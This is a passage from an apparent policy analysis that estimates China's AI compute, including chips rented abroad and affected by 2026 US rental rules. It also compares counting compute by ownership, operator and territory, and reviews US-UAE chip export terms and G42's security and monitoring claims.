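Corvino's estimate for ChinaTalk also came to 2.8 million, and the two authors did not compare their work until they had finished. Corvino began with the work of serving users, from chatbots to surveillance, and estimated that it would keep 237,000 H100-equivalents running continuously. If chips for this work are busy 55% of the time, China would need about 431,000 of them. Training adds 128,000 if training clusters run for four months a year. The total is about 558,000, which Corvino treats as the smallest stock that could do all the work.

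In the last step, Corvino assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are working at any moment, and divides 558,000 by 20% to get 2.8 million. The 20% comes from conversations and from ranges that other people have suggested. At 10% the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. Almost any result that Zakaria might plausibly have reached would have fallen in that range, so the match between the two estimates is weak evidence that 2.8 million is right.

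Corvino also seems to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes serving chips waiting for requests and training clusters between runs. If 20% is the share of chips at work at a given moment, Corvino should divide the average number of chips at work by 20%. That average is 237,000 for serving users and about 34,000 for training, which gives a total of about 1.4 million chips, half of the published figure.

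Corvino's 20% poses a further problem for a breakout estimate because it refers to chips that China has purchased, many of which are in transit or awaiting installation. Companies are unlikely to leave four fifths of their rented chips idle, because they pay for them by the hour or under long leases. The calculation therefore does not support the specific figure of a million rented chips.

A ChinaTalk reader suggested a different check, based on a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops (quadrillions of operations a second) at the end of 2025. If officials were measuring 16-bit arithmetic, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that Zakaria places inside China. If they were measuring 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000.

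### How many chips Chinese companies rent

Zakaria also simulated the rented chips. He gave a range for each cluster that Chinese companies are known to use abroad, and the one Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, in southern Malaysia, added the most uncertainty. He added ranges for data centers in America, Europe and the rest of Asia based on tender documents and press reports, then multiplied the result by a factor to account for undiscovered rentals. The size of that factor is a guess, so the range of 600,000 to 1.8 million reflects Zakaria's own uncertainty and could easily be too narrow.

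King instead set a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound, 670,000 H100-equivalents, comes from rentals that journalists have reported, and King thinks the true figure is probably close to it if the reports are accurate. For the upper bound, King started with about 16 million H100-equivalents, the number left after excluding sales to China and to companies that offer no cloud services. King then removed the data centers that serve America's leading AI developers, which left about 11 million, and sorted through the remaining unidentified buyers, which lowered the total to 9 million.

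The 9 million figure covers all the compute that anyone could rent, and other customers already use most of it. A strict count by use might include all of it, since a Chinese company could in principle open an account with any of these providers. China would then have almost 11 million H100-equivalents, more than half of the world's stock. For a breakout estimate, it makes more sense to include only the chips that Chinese companies have already reserved and those they could obtain in the first few weeks.

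On Zakaria's figures, leaving out the rented chips reduces China's total from 2.8 million to 1.8 million and increases the estimated time for any given training run by 56%. The increase is 37% if King's lower bound replaces Zakaria's median. Either increase is larger than the effect of the disagreement between ChinaTalk and Epoch AI over smuggling.

The same company can appear in both the smuggling and the rental figures. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, sold computing capacity in Southeast Asia to large Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, and Epoch AI treats the missing 50,000 as possibly smuggled. An analyst working from import records could count those 50,000 as rented chips in Malaysia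 and again as smuggled chips in China.

### The known rentals

Four deals are public in enough detail to compare. The last column is based on the earlier example of a 5×10^26-operation run at 40% utilisation, with a Blackwell chip treated as equal to 2.5 H100s, as in ChinaTalk.

| Customer | Operator and place | Chips | Time for the example run |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Tech | An Indonesian company in Jakarta | About 2,300 Blackwells | About 7 years |
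| Tencent | A Japanese cloud company | 15,000 B200s | About 13 months |
| ByteDance | Aolani Cloud, in Malaysia | About 36,000 B200s | About 5 months |
| Tencent | Oracle, in Southeast Asia (cancelled) | About 100,000 of an unknown type | About 5 months if they were H100s |

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes its cluster as 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200 systems. The cluster is far too small for a frontier run, but it could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about three weeks, which would be enough to break the draft treaty.

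Tencent's Japanese contract, which the Carnegie Endowment dates to December 2025, is worth $1.2 billion. ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani is larger. As of March 2026, Aolani planned to install about 500 Blackwell systems at a cost that could exceed $2.5 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026). An estimate made that spring could therefore have included chips that were not yet running.

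These deals are a small part of what ByteDance seems to rent. In January 2025, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer at Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies. ByteDance also rents in Europe. Nscale, a London company, serves ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary from data centers in Norway and Iceland and once got 73% of its revenue from that subsidiary, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*.

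The contracts with INF Tech, Aolani and the Japanese company total about 133,000 H100-equivalents, an eighth of Zakaria's median for rented chips. Most of the rest comes from the Johor cluster, from sites whose size Zakaria had to estimate, and from the allowance for undiscovered rentals.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that Chinese customers have reserved much of the new computing capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. This strengthens the case for counting it, because a state with long leases would not have to seek chips at the start of a breakout, when a sudden rush of orders might reveal its plans. However, a lease does not oblige an operator to defy its own government, so a customer with four years left on its lease can lose access as quickly as one that pays by the hour.

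### Could rented chips do the work?

The million or so rented chips are easier to count than to use together in one large run, because they are in many buildings in several countries, under contract to competing companies. *Weekly*, a newsletter edition on remote access to compute, discusses this problem for Europe's data centers. Methods for training one model across several sites could let developers pool scattered chips. But China's domestic chips are also scattered and owned by competing companies, so an analyst who discounts rented chips for this reason has to discount domestic ones too, or count only clusters above a certain size, wherever they are.

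Corvino estimates that about three quarters of the minimum stock of chips serves users and a quarter trains models. A government determined to break an agreement could order companies to switch chips from serving users to training, but this would shut down services that people and businesses rely on. Rented chips could reduce that disruption even if they were never used to train the forbidden model. ByteDance, for example, could serve its users from Malaysia and use its chips in China for the training run. Once the foreign operator cut off its access, ByteDance would have to choose between serving its users and continuing the run.

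Zakaria thinks Chinese developers probably can't use the rented chips for large-scale training, because signals take too long to travel between China and the data centers. A reader objected that this delay should not prevent training, which seems right. Chips training the same model have to exchange results constantly, within millionths of a second, and a signal from southern China to Malaysia takes more than a hundredth of a second. A training run split between the two countries would therefore be impractically slow. But if all the chips are in Malaysia, the developers in China only have to send instructions and data and receive the results, so a short delay doesn't matter. The reports about Alibaba and ByteDance also count against Zakaria's view.

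The same reader suggested that China's restrictions on sending its citizens' data abroad are a bigger obstacle. These may well affect what companies do now, particularly for models that learn from the behaviour of Chinese users. They would matter much less in a breakout, because the Chinese government could waive its own restrictions for a project it wanted, and a general language model can learn mostly from text that is already public.

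Secrecy is probably a more serious limit. A foreign operator can see how much power a customer's chips draw and how long they stay busy, even if it can't see what the customer is training. A state that hoped to hide its breakout would have good reason to keep the training run at home and leave ordinary work on the rented machines. Counting rented chips in full is easier to justify if the state breaks out openly, or if it begins a run legally and then refuses to stop it.

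These objections would be easier to weigh if cloud companies said who their customers were. Zakaria asked the four largest American providers what share of their compute serves companies headquartered in China, and none would say. King knows of no provider that gives the figure to the American government either. Nscale's prospectus does not name ByteDance. Outsiders therefore learn about rentals mainly from leaks, which are more likely to concern a $7 billion lease than a thousand small accounts.

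### Rentals since the November 2026 rule

American pressure reduced the rentals even before BIS began to require licences for large ones. In early November Oracle cancelled its five-year, $7 billion lease to Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in *Oracle cancels $7B Tencent AI chip lease under US pressure, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). Officials from Tencent's home province had also urged the company to use Chinese chips, so US pressure may not have been the only cause. Neither company had said which chips the lease covered, according to *Tencent scores 100,000 offshore AI chip deal with Oracle for $7 billion* (Downing, 2026). An analyst who had added the lease to China's total could therefore have been wrong by a factor of two or more, and would have had to remove it after the cancellation. Stan also relays a report that Nvidia told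 its cloud partners to keep Chinese business below 49% of their capacity.

Some Chinese companies responded by asking data center operators about reserving more capacity before the rules tightened, according to a Reuters story of 12 November based on three unnamed people. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarises the story. How much capacity the companies obtained in the week before the rule took effect is unknown.

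Lenders reacted quickly to the rule. By 25 November, four loans worth $7.8 billion to companies serving ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent faced delays, extra reviews or a shortage of lenders, though no cancellations had been reported (Faisal, *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans for ByteDance*, 2026). The largest was a $6.6 billion loan to Bridge Data Centres, partly for Malaysian sites that serve ByteDance. CFi.CN's *美AI芯片新规重挫亚洲数据中心融资 数百亿贷款骤停* (2026) lists a $480 million loan to Aolani among the four and adds that DayOne, ByteDance's largest data center supplier, has paused its planned US share listing. Banks now want borrowers to show an American export licence before they draw on a loan to buy chips (The News International, *US chip curbs trigger bank scrutiny of Asia AI data centres*, 2026).

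The supply of new chips has slowed too. Nvidia reportedly told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and Dell and Supermicro told customers there they could not deliver existing orders, according to Nanos and colleagues. Some operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips. If they succeed, Chinese companies will lose access to machines that are already running, even without a US order to switch them off.

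SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of the firm's work, *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At the price Tencent agreed with Oracle, that sum would rent about 180,000 chips for five years. This estimate is crude, because the price depends heavily on the type of chip and delayed contracts may still go ahead. Still, it suggests that the rule has so far disrupted business equal to a noticeable part of China's foreign compute, but well short of all of it.

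Most of that business seems to be future capacity. In early December, operators that already served Chinese customers were still within the 90 days BIS had given them, so the existing rentals were largely still running and a count by use would have fallen very little. But Chinese companies are preparing for a smaller supply. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance are moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *US Curbs Push Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance From Nvidia To Local Chips* (2026). SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese developers may train more of their models at home and use foreign data centers to serve users. If they do, cutting off the rented chips would interrupt services abroad but have little effect on a training run in China.

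## Counting only the compute a state's own firms own or run

A government planning a breakout would have good reason to leave rented chips out of its plans. If the United States is the rival it wants to overtake, American law applies to almost every foreign chip its developers use, and an American president would have the most reason to use that law when the breakout was discovered. Counting by ownership follows the same reasoning and excludes rented chips entirely.

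Rented chips may also save too little time to justify the risk of using them. In the earlier example, using 40,000 rented chips for 30 days shortens the training run on the state's own 60,000 chips from 244 days to 224. A planner might well accept a run 20 days longer to keep a foreign operator from noticing it and warning the rival.

Revocation is also harder to plan for than ordinary breakdowns. Chips fail throughout a long training run, but only a few at a time, so developers can keep spares. A supplier government could cut off all 40,000 rented chips in one day, probably when nobody would rent the state any others.

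Ownership is also easier to document than use. Each chip usually has one main owner, so national totals add up to the world total, and a chip in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents is not counted for both countries.

### How existing counts treat rented chips

The most complete public data on chip ownership, from Epoch AI, follow this convention. When a developer uses a cloud company's chips, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), the five American hyperscalers owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and Chinese companies owned just over 5%, or a little more than a million H100-equivalents.

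That Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips as well as rented ones. Leaving out rented chips is defensible because a foreign company could switch them off, but smuggled chips are already in Chinese possession. Adding Epoch AI's separate median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents raises the Chinese total by more than half. The 5% figure therefore understates China's reliable compute, even if only owned chips count.

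Erich Grunewald, who has also estimated chip smuggling, made a similar choice in a 2026 forecast of the compute China would acquire that year. Grunewald expected about 320,000 B300-equivalents (B300s are Nvidia Blackwell chips), with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and 25% Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips that foreign factories had made illegally through intermediaries.

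Grunewald also discussed the cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Southeast Asia, which was perhaps going to reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer. The forecast excludes it because ByteDance rents the chips rather than acquiring them, which makes sense in a forecast of acquisitions. But at that size the cluster would be nearly four fifths as large as the 320,000 B300-equivalents Grunewald expected China to acquire in a year. An analyst who uses the 320,000 figure in a breakout estimate also needs a reason to believe that ByteDance would lose the cluster almost immediately.

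### Owners, operators and chip makers

A chip's owner, operator and maker can be from different countries, and each has a different kind of control. For example, an Abu Dhabi government department owns the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, Oracle operates it, and Nvidia supplied its more than 4,000 Blackwell chips, according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, the Center for a New American Security's index of government-backed projects. Oracle could lock users out within minutes. The department could end Oracle's contract, but would then need other engineers to run the system. Nvidia could refuse to supply more chips or support, but this would take longer to have an effect.

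Counting every chip that a state's firms "own or run" would put this cloud in both the Emirati and American totals. Ownership data assign it to the Emirates and operator data to the United States. A count of the chips a state can rely on in a breakout should probably include only those that its own companies or agencies both own and run.

Governments often use the word "sovereign" without making these distinctions. Sastry and colleagues point out that a "sovereign" capability can be one that is merely in a country, or one that also belongs to a local company or group. Some governments have begun to treat these as separate demands. CSIS's *Sovereign Cloud–Sovereign AI Conundrum* reports that many now want full operational control of the clouds they use, and some also want majority local ownership.

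### American operators outside the United States

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025) is the largest study of who operates data centers outside the United States, covering 775 projects in 123 countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues examined how often a foreign government could claim authority over a data center through the company that runs it. They searched for projects in 193 countries, using an AI search tool to find news articles, government announcements and industry reports, and checked each entry by hand. Their data run to the third quarter of 2024 and include both planned and finished projects, worth $360 billion in total.

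The legal argument for this method rests on the nationality principle, under which a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The more familiar territorial principle gives a state authority over what happens within its borders. An Oracle data center in Abu Dhabi is therefore subject to Emirati law because it is in the UAE, and also to American law because an American company runs it.

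Both superpowers already have laws of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the American CLOUD Act, which makes American providers hand over data they control wherever they store it, and China's National Intelligence Law, which obliges Chinese firms to help state intelligence work abroad. Malaysia hosts both Amazon and Alibaba, so both laws affect data centers there. Because these laws concern information, an American president who wanted to shut off a customer's chips would more likely use emergency sanctions.

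Most projects don't publish how many chips they have, so Richardson and colleagues use investment value as a proxy for computing power. American companies run only 18% of the projects, but their projects tend to be large.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
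| Domestic (outside the US and China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

The most important figure for an ownership count is the share of AI investment in the sample that local companies run. It is 19% if none of the unknown operators are domestic and 44% if all of them are. The American share could be from 56% to 81%.

Richardson and colleagues say that foreign companies run about 53% of all investment, but this seems to be the sum of the American and Chinese shares. Most of the Chinese share is in China, where those companies are domestic. Without it, the foreign share is about 49%.

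The same paper also estimates how much of the world's computing power the American government might reach. It starts with an industry estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States and adds 48% of the remaining 46%, for a total of 76%. More recent data on AI chips suggest a higher figure. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If American companies run 56% of the remaining 18%, the United States has a legal claim on about 82% of the total.

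A government with a legal claim to a data center may not control it. Richardson and colleagues note that several governments may claim authority over the same data center, and that the outcome depends on each government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the governments. Oracle's executives in the United States would have strong reasons to obey an American order, but their staff in Abu Dhabi would also have to consider how the Emirati police might respond.

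#### How far to trust the review

Investment is a rough measure of computing power. Richardson and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion, although bulk discounts, local wages and shipping costs all affect how many chips a given sum buys. The Abu Dhabi cloud, for example, has a budget of $3.54 billion for about 4,000 chips, or close to $900,000 a chip, presumably because the money also pays for other things. Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance in Malaysia had about nine times as many chips of the same generation at an expected cost of around $2.5 billion, so ranking the two by investment would put the smaller one first.

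The definition of an operator is also broad, covering any company that runs a data center's operations or provides cloud services there. The starting list of American operators included Equinix, which mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers. Such a landlord can turn off the electricity but usually can't decide who logs in to a tenant's machines. The researchers checked each case by hand, which should have removed companies that supplied only money or hardware, but not landlords.

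Their search may also have biased the sample towards foreign companies. The standard question they put to the search tool asked whether a country had any "sovereign compute projects" and gave partnerships with large companies as one example. A local firm that quietly bought servers for its own use would be less likely to turn up.

Chinese companies account for none of the recorded AI investment, even though they run nearly all the AI data centers in China. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that some governments deliberately disclose little about their computing projects and that data on China are particularly sparse. The review is therefore much more useful for estimating how much of the compute in Brazil or Norway is locally controlled than for estimating China's breakout time. It is also quickly becoming outdated, since according to CNAS, governments announced more sovereign AI infrastructure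 projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024.

### How the list of sovereign states shrinks

In *AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu of the University of Oxford try to count countries directly. They consider three levels: where the data centers are, the nationality of the companies that own them, and the nationality of the companies that supply the AI chips. The study covers nine cloud providers, three each from the United States, China and Europe, which together have about 70% of the world market.

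Nine cloud companies had 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of connected data centers that customers can select by location, and 132 of these regions offered AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The AI regions were in 33 countries. Of these, 24 had chips suitable for training, and nine had only chips suited to running finished models. If only regions run by domestic companies count, the list shrinks to the United States, China and a few European countries. Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs* reports that only the United States and China remain if the chips must also come from domestic suppliers.

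| What a country needs | Countries that qualify |
|---|---|
| AI chips in one of the nine companies' cloud regions on its territory | 33 |
| Chips there that are suitable for training | 24 |
| A domestic company that runs them | The United States, China and a few in Europe |
| Domestic chip suppliers as well | The United States and China |

The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* lists 87 AI regions run by American providers, 39 by Chinese providers and six by European providers. Of these 132 regions, 26 are in the United States, so American companies must run at least 61 of the 106 elsewhere, or 58%. This is close to the 56% of AI investment in the review of 775 projects, although the two studies used different methods. The European Union contains 27 AI regions, and European providers can run at most six of them.

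These counts are a very poor guide to how many chips a country has, because a region with a few hundred chips counts the same as one with 100,000. China has 22 AI regions, nearly as many as the United States, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only about a seventh as much AI compute. An earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), found more regions with AI chips in China than in the United States, 27 against 22. Most of the Chinese regions relied on a chip that Nvidia had introduced in 2017, whereas eight of the American ones offered the H100. The researchers asked cloud company staff for chip numbers, but nobody was willing or able to give any.

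The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* recommends the same method to governments and gives the lack of quantities as its main limitation. For a breakout estimate, the restriction to public clouds may matter just as much. Companies also buy chips solely for their own use, and these are often the chips a state could rely on most in a breakout. One person Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought that smuggled chips in China were probably in such private clusters, because a public cloud that advertised them would endanger its dealings with Nvidia.

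### States with modest capacity of their own

A strict ownership count appears to leave almost every state except the United States and China with no compute. This is partly because of which companies the Oxford researchers surveyed. They acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity, and South Korea shows how much those providers can matter.

The South Korean company SK Telecom bought its own H200s and used them to train the language model A.X K1 as part of a government programme to reduce reliance on foreign models. CNAS reports that the company used between 1,024 and 1,536 chips for about 73 days. The model uses 33 billion of its weights for each token (a short piece of text) and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 2×10^24 operations, twice the limit in the draft treaty described earlier.

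An ownership count that gave South Korea zero would therefore miss a company that has already completed a run of the size the treaty would forbid. But the same 1,536 chips would take about 26 years to complete the example run of 5×10^26 operations. Whether a state has "any capacity" depends on what the agreement prohibits, and under a strict limit, the chips bought by a single telephone company could be enough to count.

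### What local ownership leaves in foreign hands

SK Telecom did not need a foreign cloud company, but it still needed Nvidia. CNAS finds that Nvidia supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects in its index, and argues that national data centers only move a country's dependence from American clouds to another part of the American supply chain. In the review of 775 projects, every AI project with available chip information used American designs. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* similarly finds that cloud products American companies market as sovereign can increase domestic control but often rearrange a country's dependencies.

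An analyst could count only chips that a state's own companies make. For China, that would leave the 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese chip makers in ChinaTalk's count, less than a third of the total. The estimated time for any training run would then be about three times the estimate based on all the chips, including rented ones.

That rule seems too strict for a breakout lasting several months, since the American chips already in Chinese data centers would keep working. Losing foreign repair and software support would reduce that stock only gradually. The rule is also difficult to apply consistently. If the location of the factory mattered, the rule would also exclude most of the United States' compute, because Nvidia relies on Taiwan to make its chips.

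Dependence on foreign suppliers matters more for how quickly a state's stock of compute can grow. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the share could be around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't obtain foreign memory chips. These limits on production would matter a lot in a breakout that took three years, but less in one that took eight months, which would depend mainly on the chips already installed.

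### Companies with more than one nationality

Counting by ownership also means treating each company as having one nationality. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies without strict legal or financial criteria, because outside investors or a building developer may own part of a data center through a joint venture. It gives some of the American company xAI's data centers as an example and says that Meta's planned Hyperion site will be another. A joint venture between American partners causes few difficulties for a national total, but one between an Emirati fund and an American cloud company could belong to either country.

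BIS goes by where a company has its headquarters. European cloud companies want a stricter test in a planned EU law on cloud computing and AI. According to the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), 25 of their chief executives asked in March for rules on ownership and "effective control" like those of the European Defence Fund. A company with a European head office and an American majority shareholder might pass the headquarters test but fail the control test.

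In a breakout, the analyst needs to know whose orders the people at the machines would follow, and neither test was designed to show that. A minority shareholder with no access to the systems could do little to stop a training run, while a foreign contractor with no shares but all the administrator passwords could end it. Shareholder records are easy to find, but information about who holds the passwords is usually private, so an ownership count loses some of its advantage in documentation where it most needs to be precise.

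### What a state could do before losing access

Some of the world's leading AI developers own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. If only the chips they own were counted, neither company would appear able to train a frontier model. This error disappears at the national level because both rent mainly from American cloud companies, whose chips are already in the American total. But when Chinese developers rent from Oracle, an ownership count leaves those chips out of China's total.

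Any use of rented chips before the cut-off would make the run finish in less than 244 days. Leaving those chips out is therefore cautious for a government planning a breakout, but optimistic for a rival that wants to intervene in time.

A state may also benefit from chips it no longer rents. Suppose its developers completed the first fifth of the example run on foreign machines while this was still legal, then copied the partly trained model home. The state's own 60,000 H100s would finish the run in 195 days instead of 244. An analyst who counted the state's chips on the day the breakout began would find no rented compute and would overestimate the breakout time by seven weeks.

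## Counting the compute that stands on a state's territory

Counting by territory credits a state with every chip on its soil, because the state can physically reach those chips. Emirati police could probably get inside any data center in Abu Dhabi within an hour, whoever owns the chips in it. The American government would have to act from a distance, through the company that runs the data center. For a state that hosts large foreign-run sites, the territorial total can be several times the ownership total.

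### The host's advantages

A foreign operator needs staff on site, and they have to obey local law. Microsoft reported almost 1,000 staff in the Emirates in a November 2025 account of its investments there. If the Emirati government ordered a data center's engineers to keep a training run going, a local court could punish any who refused within the same week, while an American court might never be able to punish those who complied. The head office could still try to lock the machines remotely, so the government could control the building and still not have working chips.

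Contracts protect the operator less than they appear to. The best known in the Gulf is the Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which Microsoft and G42 announced in April 2024 when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company. Chavez (2025) explains in *U.S. AI Statecraft*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that despite its name the agreement binds the two companies but no government. It provides for financial penalties and arbitration in London, so Microsoft would not have to go through the Emirati courts. But arbitration usually takes months or years, and a commercial penalty would be unlikely to deter a government that had decided to break an international agreement on AI.

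The building's owner, G42, may not resist the government either. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. Freifeld reports in *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips* that the ruling family and the state fund Mubadala hold stakes in the company. If the Emirati government considered taking over a foreign tenant's machines, Sheikh Tahnoon would probably help make the decision.

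### From a reported quota to licence-free chips

During President Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the two governments agreed on a framework called the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership. In the few sentences of text in the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), they promise a 1-gigawatt data center as part of a planned 5-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, "robust US security standards", and a working group within 30 days. The text does not specify the number of chips.

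The well-known figure of 500,000 chips a year comes from unnamed people who knew about the negotiations. Freifeld's two sources described a preliminary agreement that would run from 2025 until at least 2027 and perhaps 2030. G42 would get 100,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each year, and American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle would share the other 400,000. Hawkins, Leonard and Bartenstein (2025) reported the same split in *U.S. mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* and estimated that G42 would buy 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents over the life of the deal, about four times what the AI diffusion rule would have allowed it. According to both reports, the terms could change, and the quota does not appear in the framework or in the export approvals that followed.

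Those approvals came slowly. The table converts them using 16-bit arithmetic speed, by which an H100 equals about 3.2 of Nvidia's older A100s. It again treats a Blackwell chip, such as the GB300, as 2.5 H100s.

| When | Who could receive chips | Amount | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under President Biden | Microsoft, in the UAE | 21,500 A100-equivalents | About 6,800 |
| September 2025 | Microsoft, in the UAE | 60,400 more A100-equivalents, as GB300s | About 19,000 |
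| By October 2025 | Oracle and other American companies, in the UAE | Not public | Unknown |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | About 87,500 |
| November 2025 | Humain, in Saudi Arabia | Up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | About 87,500 |

The Microsoft figures are the company's own. Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) describes the October licences, which excluded G42. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced the approvals for G42 and Humain. Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025) dates them to 19 November.

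These amounts are far from the reported four-to-one split in favour of American companies. G42's approval was more than four times as large as Microsoft's September licence, although the missing figures for Oracle and others could reverse the balance. The approvals are also upper limits, so they give little indication of how many chips are running. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* says that the ambassador confirmed the delivery of a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips in May 2026, but gives no number.

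BIS went much further in July 2026. Its rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), allows Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, to receive advanced chips without a licence. So can G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries. The rule sets no limit on quantity. The exemption for government agencies does not cover state-owned companies or government contractors. Other buyers in the Emirates still need a licence, though BIS intends to look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment firm.

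The general licence requirement for the Emirates therefore no longer covers the largest buyers, so American officials can no longer use each application from Microsoft or Oracle to set new terms. Analysts have also lost one of the few public clues to how many chips might arrive, which was the size of a licence.

G42's exemption expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. To keep its approved status, the company must either "become" a US company by then or apply again. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that the rule does not define what becoming a US company means. G42 was considering selling some shares to American investors, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed in Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026).

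This is a weakness of counting by ownership. If G42 formally became an American company, an ownership count could move most of the Emirates' own compute to the United States in a day, while a territorial count would stay the same. Every chip would still be in Abu Dhabi, and the guards would still answer to the same people.

### The conditions, published and asserted

American officials have said publicly that the sites must be secure but have said very little about how. Most of the detail comes from G42 and the Emirati government.

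| Condition | In American government documents | According to G42 or Emirati officials |
|---|---|---|
| Who operates the site | American companies will operate the campus's data centers | G42 builds Stargate UAE for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle and others |
| Who may use it | American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. For licence-free chips, every end user must be on BIS's approved list | G42 screens all customers |
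| Audits | BIS will monitor compliance, by methods it does not describe | Regular audits, checks by third parties and oversight by both governments |
| Physical security and staff | "Rigorous" security requirements, without details | Locked-down sites, screened workers and no Chinese nationals on the staff |
| Reporting | Required of G42 and Humain, without details | Continuous logging, with live tracking of chips and workloads in a pilot |

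The statements about who will operate and use the campus come from *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), a US Department of Commerce press release issued the day of the announcement. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that American companies would run the data centers and offer "American-managed cloud services" in the region. According to the release, G42 will build the campus and several American companies will be partners in operating it, so G42 could run part of it. In an October 2025 study, Chavez expected OpenAI and Oracle to run the AI systems at Stargate UAE and the Emirati side to run the buildings, but the details were still pending.

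G42 calls its security system the Regulated Technology Environment. The company says the system combines physical and digital access controls, staff screening, constant monitoring and the separation of regulated chips from other systems. It follows principles from an American government catalogue of security controls. In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (2025), Al Otaiba, who promised the audits, described the system as mandatory for any approved Emirati organisation buying regulated American technology.

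When G42 (2025) welcomed its November approval, it called the environment "approved" under Commerce Department and BIS guidelines. In its statement that week, the department did not mention the environment and said BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the requirements. Both accounts may be true, since BIS could have approved the environment for earlier licences, but outsiders can't check. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) includes publishing the requirements among its policy considerations.

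The live tracking would be the most useful measure in a breakout. G42 intends to confirm where each regulated chip is and to use cryptography to record what the clusters are working on. The UAE Embassy says G42 is piloting this system and that it gives American partners a real-time view. It quotes Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, who praised the system and called it voluntary. If it is voluntary, G42 could presumably switch it off. Until American officials have a dependable view of their own, the alerts would go to G42, whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser. Semafor reports that G42's monitoring can detect changes in computing load that suggest a customer is training a dangerously large model. That would help against a rogue customer, but much less if the Emirati government had ordered the run.

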